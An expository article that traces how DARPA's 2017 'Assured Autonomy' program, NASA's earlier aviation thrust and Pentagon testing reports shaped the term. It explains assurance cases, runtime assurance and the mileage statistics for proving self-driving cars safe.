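# The Spread of the Term "Assured Autonomy" from DARPA into Academic Research

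## What assurance means, and how to tell a field from a funding label

Assured autonomy is a name for research on machines, mostly vehicles such as cars, drones and ships, that act with little human supervision and that engineers can still give good reasons to consider safe. The phrase is older than 2017, but in August of that year the US Department of Defense's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it to name a research program. University institutes, a national workshop report and a conference series have used it since, not always in the same sense. These uses may add up to a research field. Or the name may be only a funding label, which researchers adopted because a sponsor was paying for work under that name and will drop when the money goes elsewhere.

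DARPA's program page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines autonomy as a system's ability to accomplish goals independently, or with minimal supervision, in complex and unpredictable environments. Engineers usually use "assurance" to mean justified confidence, based on evidence that a system will behave safely and do its job. Sandeep Neema, the program's first manager, defined it more loosely in the briefing *Assured Autonomy* (2017) as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence", which does not itself require evidence. His scheme includes the evidence through a structure that safety engineers call an assurance case.

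### Two brakes

Neema's example was a car brake. In a manual brake-by-wire system, the driver presses a pedal, a sensor turns the pedal's position into an electrical signal, a computer works out how much braking the driver wants, and actuators press the pads against the discs. This is a cyber-physical system, a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Neema said engineers can provide safety assurance for the manual brake.

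They do it with an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about the system to the evidence for them. Neema drew one as a tree and left its boxes blank. Filled in for the manual brake, with invented but ordinary claims, it might look like this:

- Top claim: the car brakes as hard as the driver asks, and only when the driver asks.
  - Claim A: the sensor reports the pedal's position correctly. Evidence: bench tests in heat, cold and vibration.
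  - Claim B: the controller turns every pedal position into the right command. Evidence: a mathematical proof about a model of the controller, plus tests of the finished software.
  - Claim C: the actuators deliver the force that the controller commands. Evidence: endurance tests.
  - Claim D: if one part fails, a backup still stops the car. Evidence: tests in which engineers disable parts on purpose.

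The proof under claim B uses formal verification. The engineer requires the command *u*(*p*) to stay within a small tolerance ε of the right force for every pedal position *p* between 0 (released) and 1 (floored). As a formula, this is |*u*(*p*) − *F*·*p*| ≤ ε, where *F* is full braking force. The proof shows that the model satisfies the formula for every *p* in this range, whereas even thousands of tests would leave some positions untried. The proof cannot show that the model matches the real controller, so the tree also includes tests. Neema made the same reservation, saying that only the accuracy of the models and the coverage of the tests limit this kind of assurance. He added that it works only for systems that do not learn and whose environment engineers have characterized well.

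Neema's second brake avoids collisions without input from a driver. A camera films the road, a trained neural network finds obstacles in the image, and an adaptive controller determines how to brake. The top claim becomes something like "the car brakes in time for every obstacle in its path, and does not brake hard for nothing". Claims C and D still hold, because the pads grip the discs the same way whether a driver or the controller gives the command.

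Claim A in the tree has to be replaced with a claim that the system detects every obstacle soon enough, and the old evidence has no bearing on that. Bench tests can show that the camera's image is sharp, but not that the network will find the pedestrian in it, because the network's behavior comes from numbers tuned on example images, not from rules that an engineer wrote and could check. Formal verification is hard even to start, because nobody knows how to write "every image that contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels, whereas "every pedal position between 0 and 1" is easy to write down. That leaves testing on images, and a score of, say, 99.9 percent on a test set is evidence only about images that resemble the test set.

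Claim B holds only in part. If the distance to the obstacle is correct, a proof can still show that the controller gives the right command. But the adaptive controller changes as it learns how the car responds, for instance on a wet road with worn tires, so a proof about the controller on Monday may not hold on Friday. DARPA describes the problem more generally, saying that existing approaches to assurance assume a system does not learn or evolve once it is in service.

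These two problems are easy to confuse. Even when a network never changes after training, the detection claim still lacks adequate evidence. An adaptive controller may have a clear specification but change until its proof no longer applies. DARPA's term "learning-enabled component" covers both cases because it includes any component whose behavior depends on knowledge acquired through a learning process. Either problem is enough to leave the top claim unsupported, since that claim depends on all of its branches.

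Neema proposed keeping the tree but acknowledging its weak leaves. The network's test score becomes conditional evidence, which supports its claim only while a stated condition holds, for example that the camera's images resemble the training images. An assurance monitor, which is software in the car, checks the condition during the drive. In thick fog the condition fails, and a dynamic assurance case, which a computer re-evaluates in operation, records that the score no longer supports the detection claim. The car can then slow down or hand over to a simpler controller that engineers already trust, a technique called runtime assurance that predates the program. DARPA calls the whole arrangement continual assurance. Engineers give provisional assurance at design time, and then they and their software monitor, update and evaluate it in operation. Anyone who relies on the monitor to detect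 fog also has to show that it will, and deciding whether an image "resembles" the training images is difficult.

### Why driving the car is not enough

One could try to replace the argument with road testing. If an automated car kills fewer people than human drivers over enough miles, it hardly matters why. Neema said this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion, citing the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The miles and years do come from a 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, in which Kalra and Paddock calculated them using standard statistics.

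They started from the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. Suppose first that the test cars never have a fatal crash. If *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a death, the number of clean miles needed to claim that reliability with confidence *C* is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers would take 275 million miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

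Real cars will have fatal crashes, though, and the public will want to know whether they have fewer than people do. Suppose the true rate is 20 percent lower than the human one. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at 95 percent confidence. With *H* for the human death rate per mile (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) and λ for the cars' rate (0.872 × 10⁻⁸), the answer is

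*n* = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ)]² ≈ 11.3 billion miles,

where the two numbers in the numerator come from the normal distribution and stand for the chosen confidence and detection chance. The same fleet would take 518 years. Because the gap between the two rates enters as a square in the denominator, small improvements are much harder to demonstrate than large ones: a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles. The $6 billion is another matter. It appears nowhere in Kalra and Paddock's report, and Neema gave no working for it. It comes to about 55 cents a mile.

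These numbers prove less than their size suggests. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post on robot cars, argues that nobody has to show a small improvement over human drivers before release, only that the car is unlikely to be much worse. Kalra and Paddock had already acknowledged that testing whether the cars are no more than slightly worse might take fewer miles. Measuring more common events also takes fewer miles. A 20 percent improvement in reported crashes, as opposed to deaths, would show up after 65 million miles, or three years with the same fleet.

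Testers can also choose which situations to test. Zhao and Peng (2017), at the University of Michigan, claimed that concentrating tests on dangerous situations could cut the distance by a factor of 300 to 100,000. At face value, that would reduce 11 billion miles to between 37 million and 110,000. But the saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous and how often they arise, and any claim to know this also needs evidence. Zhao and Peng wrote that the technique needed more research.

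The journal version of *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) points out a remaining difficulty: developers will improve a car while they test it, so still more miles may be necessary. This bears directly on machines that learn, because every retraining of the vision network raises the question of whether earlier miles still count. The paper draws the defensible conclusion that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release, and that developers also need simulation, mathematical modeling and other methods.

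### How a program's name becomes an academic's word

The United States created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018). A small staff of about 220 government employees, nearly 100 of them program managers, oversees about 250 programs. Companies and universities do most of the research under contract. A program manager picks a problem, names it, divides it into parts and invites outside teams to compete for funding.

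Academics hear a program's name before they receive any money from it. In July 2017 the agency posted a notice, DARPA's *Assured Autonomy Proposers Day* (2017), inviting possible applicants to hear about the coming call, and someone copied it to a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems. Neema gave his briefing on August 15, and DARPA (2017) announced the program to the public a day later. The formal solicitation, which sets out the problem and the rules for proposals, comes with or after a proposers' day, and the time to respond can be short. For a later program, DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2022) went out on June 1 with a deadline of June 13 for abstracts. Twelve days is too short to start a new line of research, so a group is more likely to describe what it already does in the words of the call.

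After the awards, teams needed a shared vocabulary to work together. Neema had told applicants that he expected to fund several teams and that those without a complete proposal should expect to join a larger one. One team's evidence had to fit into another team's assurance case, which is difficult unless both mean the same thing by "evidence". The vocabulary then passed into papers and careers. Vardhan, who worked with a Vanderbilt University team, lists two papers under the program's name on a personal page. Neither title contains "assured autonomy", but one contains "learning-enabled", the adjective the program uses. An agenda of the National Academies (2023), which advise the US government on science, lists Neema as a Vanderbilt professor and former program manager briefing a committee on the program.

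### Five tests

Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, call names of this sort umbrella terms, meaning labels that gather several lines of research under one promise to society, so that scientists can ask for money and sponsors can justify giving it. Their main case is nanotechnology. The word was in use through the 1990s, but many of the scientists were content to call their work materials science or chemistry. In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which brought many government agencies together, and the word took hold. Institutes renamed themselves, and scientists put the word in their proposals. People even used two Nobel Prizes, awarded in 1986 and 1996, to argue for the importance of nanotechnology, though the prizewinning work had been valued without the label. People tend to apply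 a successful label to older work, which can mislead anyone tracing the name's history.

Rip and Voß also ask whether such terms merely reflect the latest fashion in funding and disappear with the next one. They answer that the term may disappear while the institutions that grew up around it remain. A name and a body of work can therefore fare differently, and a test for one is not automatically a test for the other. Rip and Voß offer no checklist. The five tests below draw on their account but go beyond it in places.

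1. Do people who use the name share a problem, with agreed measures of progress on it? This test is not in Rip and Voß, and it is stricter than their account: nanotechnology became established while its scope stayed so wide that the European Commission took to using the plural. The reason for including it is that, without common measures, two groups can use one name for years and have no way to tell which has done better.

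2. Do conferences or journals under the name recur? Here Rip and Voß supply numbers, from a count by another scholar: 18 journals devoted to nanotechnology by 1998, and 165 by 2010, of which 142 were still publishing. Survival matters more than launches.

3. Are there posts and training under the name, such as institutes, professorships and degree courses? Rip and Voß treat specialized organizations, including education and training programs, as the stage at which a term becomes an institution.

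4. Do several independent funders pay for the work? In the nanotechnology case, governments in other countries followed the American initiative with programs of their own. Turning that observation into a requirement is a step that Rip and Voß do not take.

5. Do people use the name whom the first sponsor does not pay? This one is also an addition. Its starting point is a remark of theirs about sustainability research, where they found a grey zone between dedicated work and the relabeling of existing work solely to qualify for funds. A researcher who adopts a sponsor's word while taking the sponsor's money could be doing either. Someone who adopts it with no such reward probably finds it useful.

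None of the tests has a natural threshold, and one sponsor with enough money could fund venues and posts for a while. Neema's schedule ran from 2018 to 2022, so use of the name after those years is better evidence of a lasting field than use during them.

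## Before 2017: runtime assurance and earlier uses of the phrase

NASA was using the phrase "assured autonomy" for one of its main lines of aviation research before DARPA adopted it. NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, presented a new aeronautics strategy in the summer of 2013. *NASA announces new strategic vision for aeronautics research* (2013) is dated August 15, exactly four years before Neema briefed DARPA's applicants. The last of the strategy's six "strategic thrusts" was "Assured Autonomy for Aviation Transformation", and NASA slides from September 2014 list it under that full name.

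Belcastro (2014), in *Safety-Assured Autonomy Technologies for Future Air Transportation*, used the variant "safety-assured autonomy" for aircraft that stay safe through failures, bad weather and damage, with or without a pilot aboard. The phrase "assured autonomy" existed by 2013, but somebody may well have used it earlier, since both words are ordinary English.

### NASA's sixth thrust

In its early years the thrust was mostly about drones. Waggoner (2015), in *Statement of Dr. Edgar G. Waggoner*, told a U.S. House committee that the near-term job was to get unmanned aircraft into the same airspace as other aircraft. NASA was working out how a drone could sense and avoid other aircraft without a pilot on board, which radio frequencies should carry its control signals, and what a ground station should show its operator. The next step would be a traffic management system for small drones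 at low altitude, with corridors and geofences, which are virtual boundaries that a drone must not cross. Waggoner said that autonomous systems would need new methods of verification and certification, but most of the projects he described would have made sense for remotely piloted aircraft with hardly any autonomy.

NASA published its first implementation plan for the six thrusts in 2015. The plan's objective for the sixth was to enable autonomous systems that use highly intelligent machines to maximize aviation's benefits to society. NASA's *Strategic Implementation Plan 2017 Update* (2017) kept that objective and divided the work into three periods. Until 2025, aviation would have "bounded autonomy", in which machines would perform single functions and engineers would assure them by limiting the conditions in which they operate. Between 2025 and 2035, machines would become trusted and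 carry out whole missions. NASA expected "assured autonomy", the term in the thrust's name, only after 2035, when networks of machines would work toward policy-level goals set by people.

In the 2017 plan, NASA mentions machine learning several times, mostly as something to use. It planned to borrow machine learning advances from other industries and to test how well learning functions adapt to conditions nobody planned for. It expected advanced machine learning in aircraft between 2025 and 2035, assured through "advanced prognostic approaches", but did not explain that phrase.

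*ARMD Strategic Thrust 6* (Ballin, 2016), an August 2016 roadmap named after NASA's Aeronautics Research Mission Directorate, has more detail. Mark Ballin divided the thrust into five research themes: design, assurance, teamwork between people and machines, putting autonomy into service, and testing. Under these he listed thirty research challenges. None has "learning" in its title, but in the details Ballin asked for design methods that keep a system's behavior predictable as it learns, runtime assurance that detects and averts unsafe results, and ways to keep an adaptive system certified throughout its life. Together these come close to what DARPA announced a year later, but they are a few lines in a list that also includes self-healing aircraft, public concern about privacy, and machines that understand natural language.

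In Ballin's vision for 2025, intelligent machines would take on ill-defined, unstructured tasks only where safety did not depend on the result. DARPA, by contrast, wanted to use learning components in safety-critical roles.

NASA's use of the name counts against the view that the term began and ended with DARPA's funding, especially since the thrust still appears in NASA's *Strategic Implementation Plan* (2019). It is much weaker evidence that assured autonomy was a research field. Someone choosing radio frequencies for drones under NASA's thrust and someone proving properties of a neural network under DARPA's program were both working on "assured autonomy", but they had no common problem or way to measure progress.

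### What the Defense Department wanted

The Defense Department had a problem much closer to DARPA's. In 2010 an Air Force report on future technology, *Technology Horizons*, said that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems, but that they could certify only the less autonomous ones because they lacked suitable ways to verify the others. An October 2013 poster from the Air Force Research Laboratory, *Trust and Certification of Autonomous Systems*, described the same problem. It proposed replacing exhaustive tests with mathematical proofs where possible, and putting bounds on the failures that neither tests nor predictions could rule out.

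In April 2014 a new Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group met at the Naval Research Laboratory and tried to define the problem using the example of a robot that goes to the store for a gallon of milk. "Get the milk" is an explicit task that somebody will write into the specification. "Don't run over people" is an implicit task that must always hold but that somebody may forget to write down. The group thought that autonomous systems have no corner cases in the usual sense, because the whole system is one massive corner case. It also worried that bystanders would trust robots too readily. Members had seen people who distrusted a robot watch it work safely for a few minutes and then wander in front of it, though they still had no good reason to trust it.

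The group's core question was how much evidence is enough. Regulators have thresholds for this, but the members considered the foundations of those thresholds "murky at best". They argued that the existing processes can't be extended to new kinds of machine because nobody fully understands why they work. This problem is more basic than a shortage of tools, and the research programs that followed did not obviously resolve it.

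A year later a working group of military laboratories and test centers wrote the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015). It named learning and adaptive software as the hardest part of an autonomous system to test, largely because of what engineers call state-space explosion. Suppose that a drone's decision depends on 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it has a satellite signal or whether another aircraft is near. There are about a billion combinations, and each further condition doubles the number. If the decision also depends on what happened a minute ago, the number grows again. The group set five goals:

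- requirements precise enough for a computer to check;
- proofs and other evidence at every stage of design;
- test results that carry over from early research to final trials;
- monitoring in operation, with recovery from bad decisions;
- assurance cases that engineers can reuse.

The working group had already described most of DARPA's package: proof at design time, monitoring in operation, and an assurance case. It wanted the safety argument to rely on real-time monitoring as well as on tests, but it did not go as far as a dynamic assurance case. Neema added that, which was a real contribution, though a smaller one than if the program had started from nothing.

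The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, made similar recommendations. In July 2012 it asked for test techniques designed for autonomy, and said that the military's existing autonomous technology had bypassed formal testing because of the pressing demands of recent wars. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* of June 2016 urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, listed some systems' ability to learn as one of the obstacles to trusting them, and called for a new approach to testing software that learns and adapts.

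### How runtime assurance works

Until then, the main safeguard had mostly been a person. The 2015 strategy describes a drone's human operator as its monitor, kill switch and recovery mechanism. At a NASA workshop in January 2016, two university engineers described drones with adaptive controllers that had passed through official reviews with no extra scrutiny. *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies et al., 2016) reports one of them explaining that a human could always take manual control, and that this had been enough to reassure the reviewers. A machine that flies out of radio contact, or has to react in a fifth of a second, needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on a human operator.

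Runtime assurance gives the operator's job to software. The classic account, computer scientist Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), describes a design called the Simplex architecture. Sha explained the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that has not been proved correct and a slow one that has. The fast program runs first and passes its output to the slow one. If the list is already in order, the slow program confirms this in a single pass; otherwise, it sorts the list. As long as the fast program cannot damage the items, the final list is always in order, and it is usually ready quickly.

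A controller for a physical machine has three parts in this design:

- an untrusted controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network;
- a trusted backup, which may be slow or clumsy but is simple enough to verify;
- a decision module, also verified, which watches the machine and switches to the backup in time.

Switching "in time" means switching while the backup can still keep the machine safe. Let *S* be the set of safe states, in which nothing bad has happened yet, and let *R* be the set of states from which the backup, if it takes over now, will keep the machine inside *S* from then on. *R* is smaller than *S*. A car one meter from a wall and heading toward it at highway speed is still in *S*, since it has not hit anything, but it is outside *R* because no brake can prevent the crash. The decision module has to start switching slightly before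 the machine leaves *R*, because checking and switching take time. If that delay is *t*, the untrusted controller can stay in charge only while every state the machine could reach within *t*, whatever the controller does, lies in *R*.

For a machine that should stay near a steady condition, such as an aircraft in level flight, engineers can sometimes describe a usable part of *R* with one inequality:

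*x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1.

Here *x* lists how far the speed, pitch angle and so on are from where they should be, and *P* is a table of weights. Engineers choose *P* so that every state satisfying the inequality is safe and the left-hand side keeps shrinking whenever the backup is in control. A state that starts within the limit therefore stays within it. Finding such a *P* is a standard calculation when the machine's equations are linear, but much harder when they are not.

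Braking is easier to picture. A car travels at speed *v* toward a stationary obstacle, and the backup does nothing but brake, with deceleration *a*. Stopping takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the car covers *v*²/2*a* before it stops. During the delay *t* it covers a further *vt*. The decision module must therefore switch when the gap falls to

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

At 20 meters per second (45 miles per hour), with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance is 4 + 40 = 44 meters. With 60 meters to go, the neural network can still control the vehicle, but at 44 meters the brakes come on regardless of the network's output.

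The formula assumes that the car's speed stays constant during the delay. If the untrusted controller could be accelerating the car at 3 m/s² when the switch comes, the car would be moving at 20.6 m/s when the brakes engage, and the distance would rise to about 46.5 meters. A careful engineer uses the larger number because the method is meant to assume nothing about what the untrusted controller will do.

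This appeals to anyone who wants to use machine learning because the argument depends only on a proof about a few lines of arithmetic, tests of a brake, and a trustworthy measurement of speed and distance. An engineer could retrain the network every night and the argument would still hold, provided that the network steers and accelerates but does not supply the measurements.

### Where it breaks

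That proviso fails for Neema's automatic brake, where the learned component detects the obstacle. If the decision module gets the gap from the same network, it is subject to the same errors. Suppose the network overestimates the gap by 10 meters. The module switches when its estimate is 44 meters, but the true gap is 34. After the delay, 30 meters remain and the car needs 40 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. If the network misses the obstacle altogether, the module never switches. A separate radar would help, but the safety claim would then depend on the radar. Steve Young, a NASA engineer at the 2016 workshop, said the general requirement was two independent sources for any information that safety depends on. He described a small box that warns when a drone is nearing a boundary and does not rely on satellite positioning alone.

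The backup may also work less well than its designers think. On a wet road that halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 80 meters, and the car in the example would reach the obstacle at about 14 m/s even with a perfect sensor. A car can usually stop, but some machines have no simple safe state to retreat to. An airplane can't stop in flight, and cutting a drone's engine over a crowd is unsafe. Participants at the 2016 workshop broadly liked the idea of an envelope that keeps an aircraft out of danger, but they left open how to know that the state it retreats to is truly safe. Some thought it best to begin with easier missions, and one suggested solving monitoring first and recovery later.

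Even defining the boundary is hard for aircraft. Belcastro pointed out that control engineers have no measurable definition of flight safety, and that accidents come from combinations of failures, weather and upsets whose effects do not simply add up. She wanted a monitor that predicts faster than real time whether a safe landing, or at worst a descent by parachute, is still possible. Such a monitor would compute *R* in flight, for an aircraft that may already be damaged.

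A cautious switching point can make the car brake unnecessarily. An engineer who plans for wet roads will set the switch at 84 meters. On a dry road, the car will then brake hard at nearly twice the necessary distance for every parked truck ahead, including those the untrusted controller was about to steer around. Switching back causes trouble as well. If control returns to the network as soon as the state is back inside the limit, the network may drive straight up to the limit again, and the car will lurch between the two controllers. Engineers usually prevent this by requiring a wider margin for switching back than for switching over, which keeps the backup in charge even longer. Such a system can be perfectly safe but useless. The claim in the earlier example was that the car brakes in time *and* does not brake hard unnecessarily, and runtime assurance supports only the first half.

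### From the Air Force to an aviation standard

In 2013, Matthew Clark of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues completed a study of runtime assurance for complex cyber-physical systems. The Defense Department used the study's definition of runtime assurance in its 2015 strategy. Under this definition, runtime assurance is an argument supported by evidence, like an assurance case, but the argument relies on monitoring, prediction and recovery during operation instead of tests beforehand.

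The strategy's vocabulary follows Simplex closely. The strategy has an untrusted component, a certified "baseline" component that keeps critical functions going under limited conditions, and a certified monitor and switch. It adds a "transition" component, which brings the machine from whatever state the untrusted controller left it in to one where the baseline can take over. For example, a drone that the untrusted controller has put into a steep dive may need a special maneuver to level out before a simple autopilot can fly it home. Basic Simplex avoids this case by switching early enough. The transition component lets the system recover from more states, but it must also be verified.

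The Air Force was already using a closely related method. Since 2014, some of its F-16 fighters have carried an automatic system that predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, rolls the wings level and pulls up at the last moment. The untrusted controller here is the human pilot, who may have fainted under high acceleration. The system waits until the last moment because pilots would soon switch it off if it interfered with ordinary low flying.

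In 2017 ASTM International, a body that publishes voluntary technical standards, issued F3269, on methods to "safely bound" the flight behavior of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. Manufacturers cannot certify these untrusted functions in the usual way, so the standard surrounds them with a safety monitor, a switch and recovery functions that manufacturers can certify. The Air Force's scheme divides the work the same way, but that does not prove the standard came from it, because other people were building similar things. At the 2016 workshop Tom Apker of the Naval Research Laboratory presented a "safety cage" for autonomous systems, with rules written in a formal logic of time and a controller derived from game theory. Andrew Lacher of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, suggested leaving safety to deterministic modules and keeping anything more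 sophisticated outside them. By then much of the aviation world shared the idea, so a standard was perhaps the natural next step, and it did not depend on DARPA's program.

### Three communities in 2016

People who worked on runtime assurance had a sound architecture but few ways to give it the information it needed. Their guarantees assumed that the monitor had accurate information about the machine's position and surroundings, which was in doubt for a camera-driven car. They also lacked official acceptance. The 2015 strategy lists the absence of verification during operation as a gap. It also states that builders would have to develop ways to constrain learning systems, and get those methods into the verification process, before the military could field such systems without exhaustive tests.

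By contrast, the arguments in safety cases could draw on almost any kind of evidence, and European regulators had relied on them for more than a decade for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft electronics. But engineers wrote the cases largely by hand, judged them subjectively and could seldom reuse them. American regulations often left the safety argument implicit and relied on tradition and on how similar systems had failed, which was little help with a machine unlike any before it. A conventional safety case was also finished before the machine went into service and did not change with operating conditions such as fog.

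Neural network researchers had shown by 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misread an image, but their proof tools could handle only very small networks. The workshop's organizers also reported that certification standards did not adequately address a system's ability to learn, and one group of participants asked for a new standard that would give some credit for a theoretical proof.

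## 2017–2018: DARPA's program and its targets

Sandeep Neema opened his briefing of August 15, 2017 with the testing problem that the Pentagon had been describing for years. He quoted the Defense Science Board's 2016 study on the need for trust, and the Defense Department's 2015 strategy on why nobody can test every state and input of an autonomous system. His stated goal was to "guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments", which, taken literally, includes an opponent who deliberately tries to fool the machine. DARPA wrote "uncertain environments" instead in its March 2019 budget request. That goal is easier to meet, because a monitor that copes with fog may still fail against someone who chooses inputs to get past it.

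The public announcement came the next day. Its headline also used "guarantee", but in the text DARPA (2017) promised only evidence that a system meets its stated goals, and "a measure of assurance" that can change along with the system. DARPA contrasted this goal-oriented approach, which starts from what the system must achieve and accepts any evidence that it does, with standards that prescribe a process. A process standard might require developers to trace every line of code to a requirement, which makes no sense for the millions of numbers inside a neural network. DARPA called the goal-oriented approach "arguably" more suitable for systems that learn.

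DARPA was also skeptical of simulation, which it said gives very little confidence about rare events with severe consequences. The program still funded simulation, but to search for failures rather than accumulate successful runs. Neema wanted simulators that drive a system into behavior its designers had not expected.

DARPA posted the formal solicitation, HR001117S0045, on August 18. Abstracts were due on September 6 and full proposals on October 19. *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017), a trade-press notice in Military & Aerospace Electronics, used the example of unmanned aircraft that share controlled airspace with passenger planes. This had also been an early concern of NASA's "assured autonomy" thrust.

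### A deliberately broad definition

On its program page, DARPA defines a learning-enabled component as one "whose behavior is driven by 'background knowledge' acquired and updated through a 'learning process'" while it operates in a dynamic and unstructured environment. DARPA's examples show that it meant to include networks that stop learning before they go into service, although a strict reading of the definition might exclude them. The examples are classifiers trained on labeled data, control policies learned through trial and reward, and algorithms that learn how a machine responds to commands. Neema's slides add decision trees and statistical methods.

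DARPA intentionally kept the scope broad because it wanted tools that engineers could apply to different kinds of learning, so that a change of algorithm would not make them useless. This is realistic for some tools, such as a monitor that only compares a component's inputs with its training data. Such a monitor can work for a neural network or a decision tree because it doesn't depend on the component's internal workings. It is less realistic for proofs, which usually depend on the equations of one kind of component.

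A broad definition also makes it easy to relabel existing work. Almost anyone who applied machine learning to vehicles could truthfully say they worked on learning-enabled components.

DARPA's other central term, continual assurance, covers functional correctness as well as safety, so a car that is safe only because it never drives does not qualify. Engineers must also keep the assurance up to date as "the system and its environment" evolve, whether an adaptive controller changes over time or fog makes a fixed network unreliable. The Pentagon's test office was still using this definition in May 2022, when William Martin was leading the project.

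### Four areas and what passes between them

Neema divided the work into four technical areas, each of which depended on the others for something:

| Technical area | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Design for assurance | Platform descriptions and challenge problems | Evidence and conditional evidence for the assurance case; conditions for the monitors to check |
| Assurance monitoring and control | Platform descriptions and challenge problems; conditions from the design teams | Monitored evidence for the assurance case; working monitors for the vehicle |
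| Dynamic assurance | Platform descriptions and challenge problems; evidence from the design and monitoring teams | An assurance case that a computer can re-evaluate in the vehicle |
| Integration and experimentation platforms | Tools, monitors and assurance cases | Vehicles, simulators and challenge problems for everyone else; demonstrations |

*Design for assurance* covered everything engineers do before a machine goes into service. Neema listed a system's architecture, formal proof and test coverage as sources of conditional evidence. The architecture can count as evidence because of how the parts connect. For example, if every command to the brakes has to pass through a checked module, a faulty network cannot release the brakes on its own. The proofs were to cover safety, meaning that something bad never happens, and liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. Neema also asked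 for tools that generate monitors automatically from a design.

*Assurance monitoring and control* covered both the monitors and the learning process. DARPA wanted algorithms that stay within safety constraints while they learn, so that a drone learning by trial and error would not dive into the ground. The monitors had to enforce hard safety limits, check that the architecture was intact, and detect when conditions had drifted from the training data. When conditions had drifted, they also had to estimate how much worse the learned component was performing.

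*Dynamic assurance* required engineers to write assurance cases differently. A conventional case is a document that experts read and judge. Neema asked for a formal semantics, meaning exact rules for what a claim means and when its evidence supports it, so that a computer could work out whether the argument is valid and how much confidence it deserves. Neema also assigned the dynamic assurance teams to guide the design and monitoring teams and to fit the design evidence into one coherent case.

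*Integration and experimentation platforms* supplied the vehicles. Neema's example was an unmanned surface ship. In the first phase, it would learn to recognize other vessels and work out how each should behave under COLREGS, the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. In the second, it would learn the tactics of a fleeing ship and choose its own course to pursue it. In the third, it would learn how both ships move. The first two phases would end with demonstrations in simulation, and the third with a demonstration using a physical stand-in for the ship.

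### Following one piece of conditional evidence

Neema's diagrams show conditional evidence moving from design to monitoring to the assurance case, but he gave no worked example. The automatic brake can serve as one, using invented numbers.

Take again the car that needs 44 meters to stop from 20 meters per second, with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds. A neural network estimates the gap to the obstacle, and a simple controller brakes when the estimate falls to 50 meters. Let *g* be the true gap, *ĝ* the network's estimate, *v* the speed and *a* the braking. The design team proves:

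if |*ĝ* − *g*| ≤ 5, *v* ≤ 20 and *a* ≥ 5, then the car stops before it reaches the obstacle.

When the estimate is 50 meters and the error is at most 5, the true gap is at least 45 meters, one more than the car needs. But the proof doesn't establish that the network's error stays within 5 meters, so the result supports the claim "the car stops in time" only as long as three conditions hold.

The monitoring team receives the conditions. Speed is easy to check and braking fairly easy, but the network's error is hard to check because a monitor that could measure the true gap would make the network unnecessary. Instead, the team might measure how closely each camera image resembles the training images, then use past tests to estimate how often the error exceeds 5 meters at that degree of resemblance. For example, this might happen in 0.1 percent of encounters in clear weather and 10 percent in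 fog. The monitor passes the current estimate to the assurance case.

There, software combines this doubt with the doubts about everything else the top claim depends on, such as working actuators. Suppose the other doubts add up to another 0.1 percent. If the top claim follows whenever all its supporting claims are true, its chance of being false is at most the sum of the doubts, even when one cause could produce several failures. Confidence in the top claim is then at least 99.8 percent in clear weather but only 89.9 percent in fog. If the designers have set a minimum of 99 percent, the car has to respond to the fog, and the obvious response is to slow down.

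At 10 meters per second, the vehicle needs only 12 meters to stop, so a controller that still brakes at an estimated 50 meters can tolerate an error of just under 38 meters. The same argument then holds under a much weaker condition, and the monitor may well show that errors of 38 meters are rare even in fog, which would restore the claim. This doesn't help if the network misses the obstacle entirely, because then there is no estimate to bound.

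This handoff gives each of the three communities of 2016 something it had lacked. People who verify neural networks can prove a modest result and leave others to monitor its assumptions. People who build runtime monitors learn which conditions matter, including whether the machine's perception is reliable. People who write assurance cases get evidence that changes while the machine is running. The 2015 strategy had already called for all three kinds of work, and Neema specified what should pass from one to the next.

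At least one team adopted almost the same idea. Penn Engineering describes an architecture that it says elaborates on DARPA's vision. Its design-time analysis gives guarantees under assumptions about the vehicle's surroundings, and its run-time monitors help ensure that those assumptions hold. The weak point is that the monitor cannot measure the network's error and uses image resemblance instead. If resemblance is a poor guide to that error, the assurance case's figure of 99.8 percent will be precise but wrong.

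### The targets

Neema gave targets for each phase but labeled the slide "illustration purposes". Applicants had to propose their own measures to fit the same objectives.

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions that design tools can handle | 10 or more, without learning | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learning-enabled components, and their complexity | None | 1–2, low | 2–4, medium | 4–6, high |
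| Monitoring overhead | None given | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | None given | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials, as a share of the starting point | 10,000–100,000 trials | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

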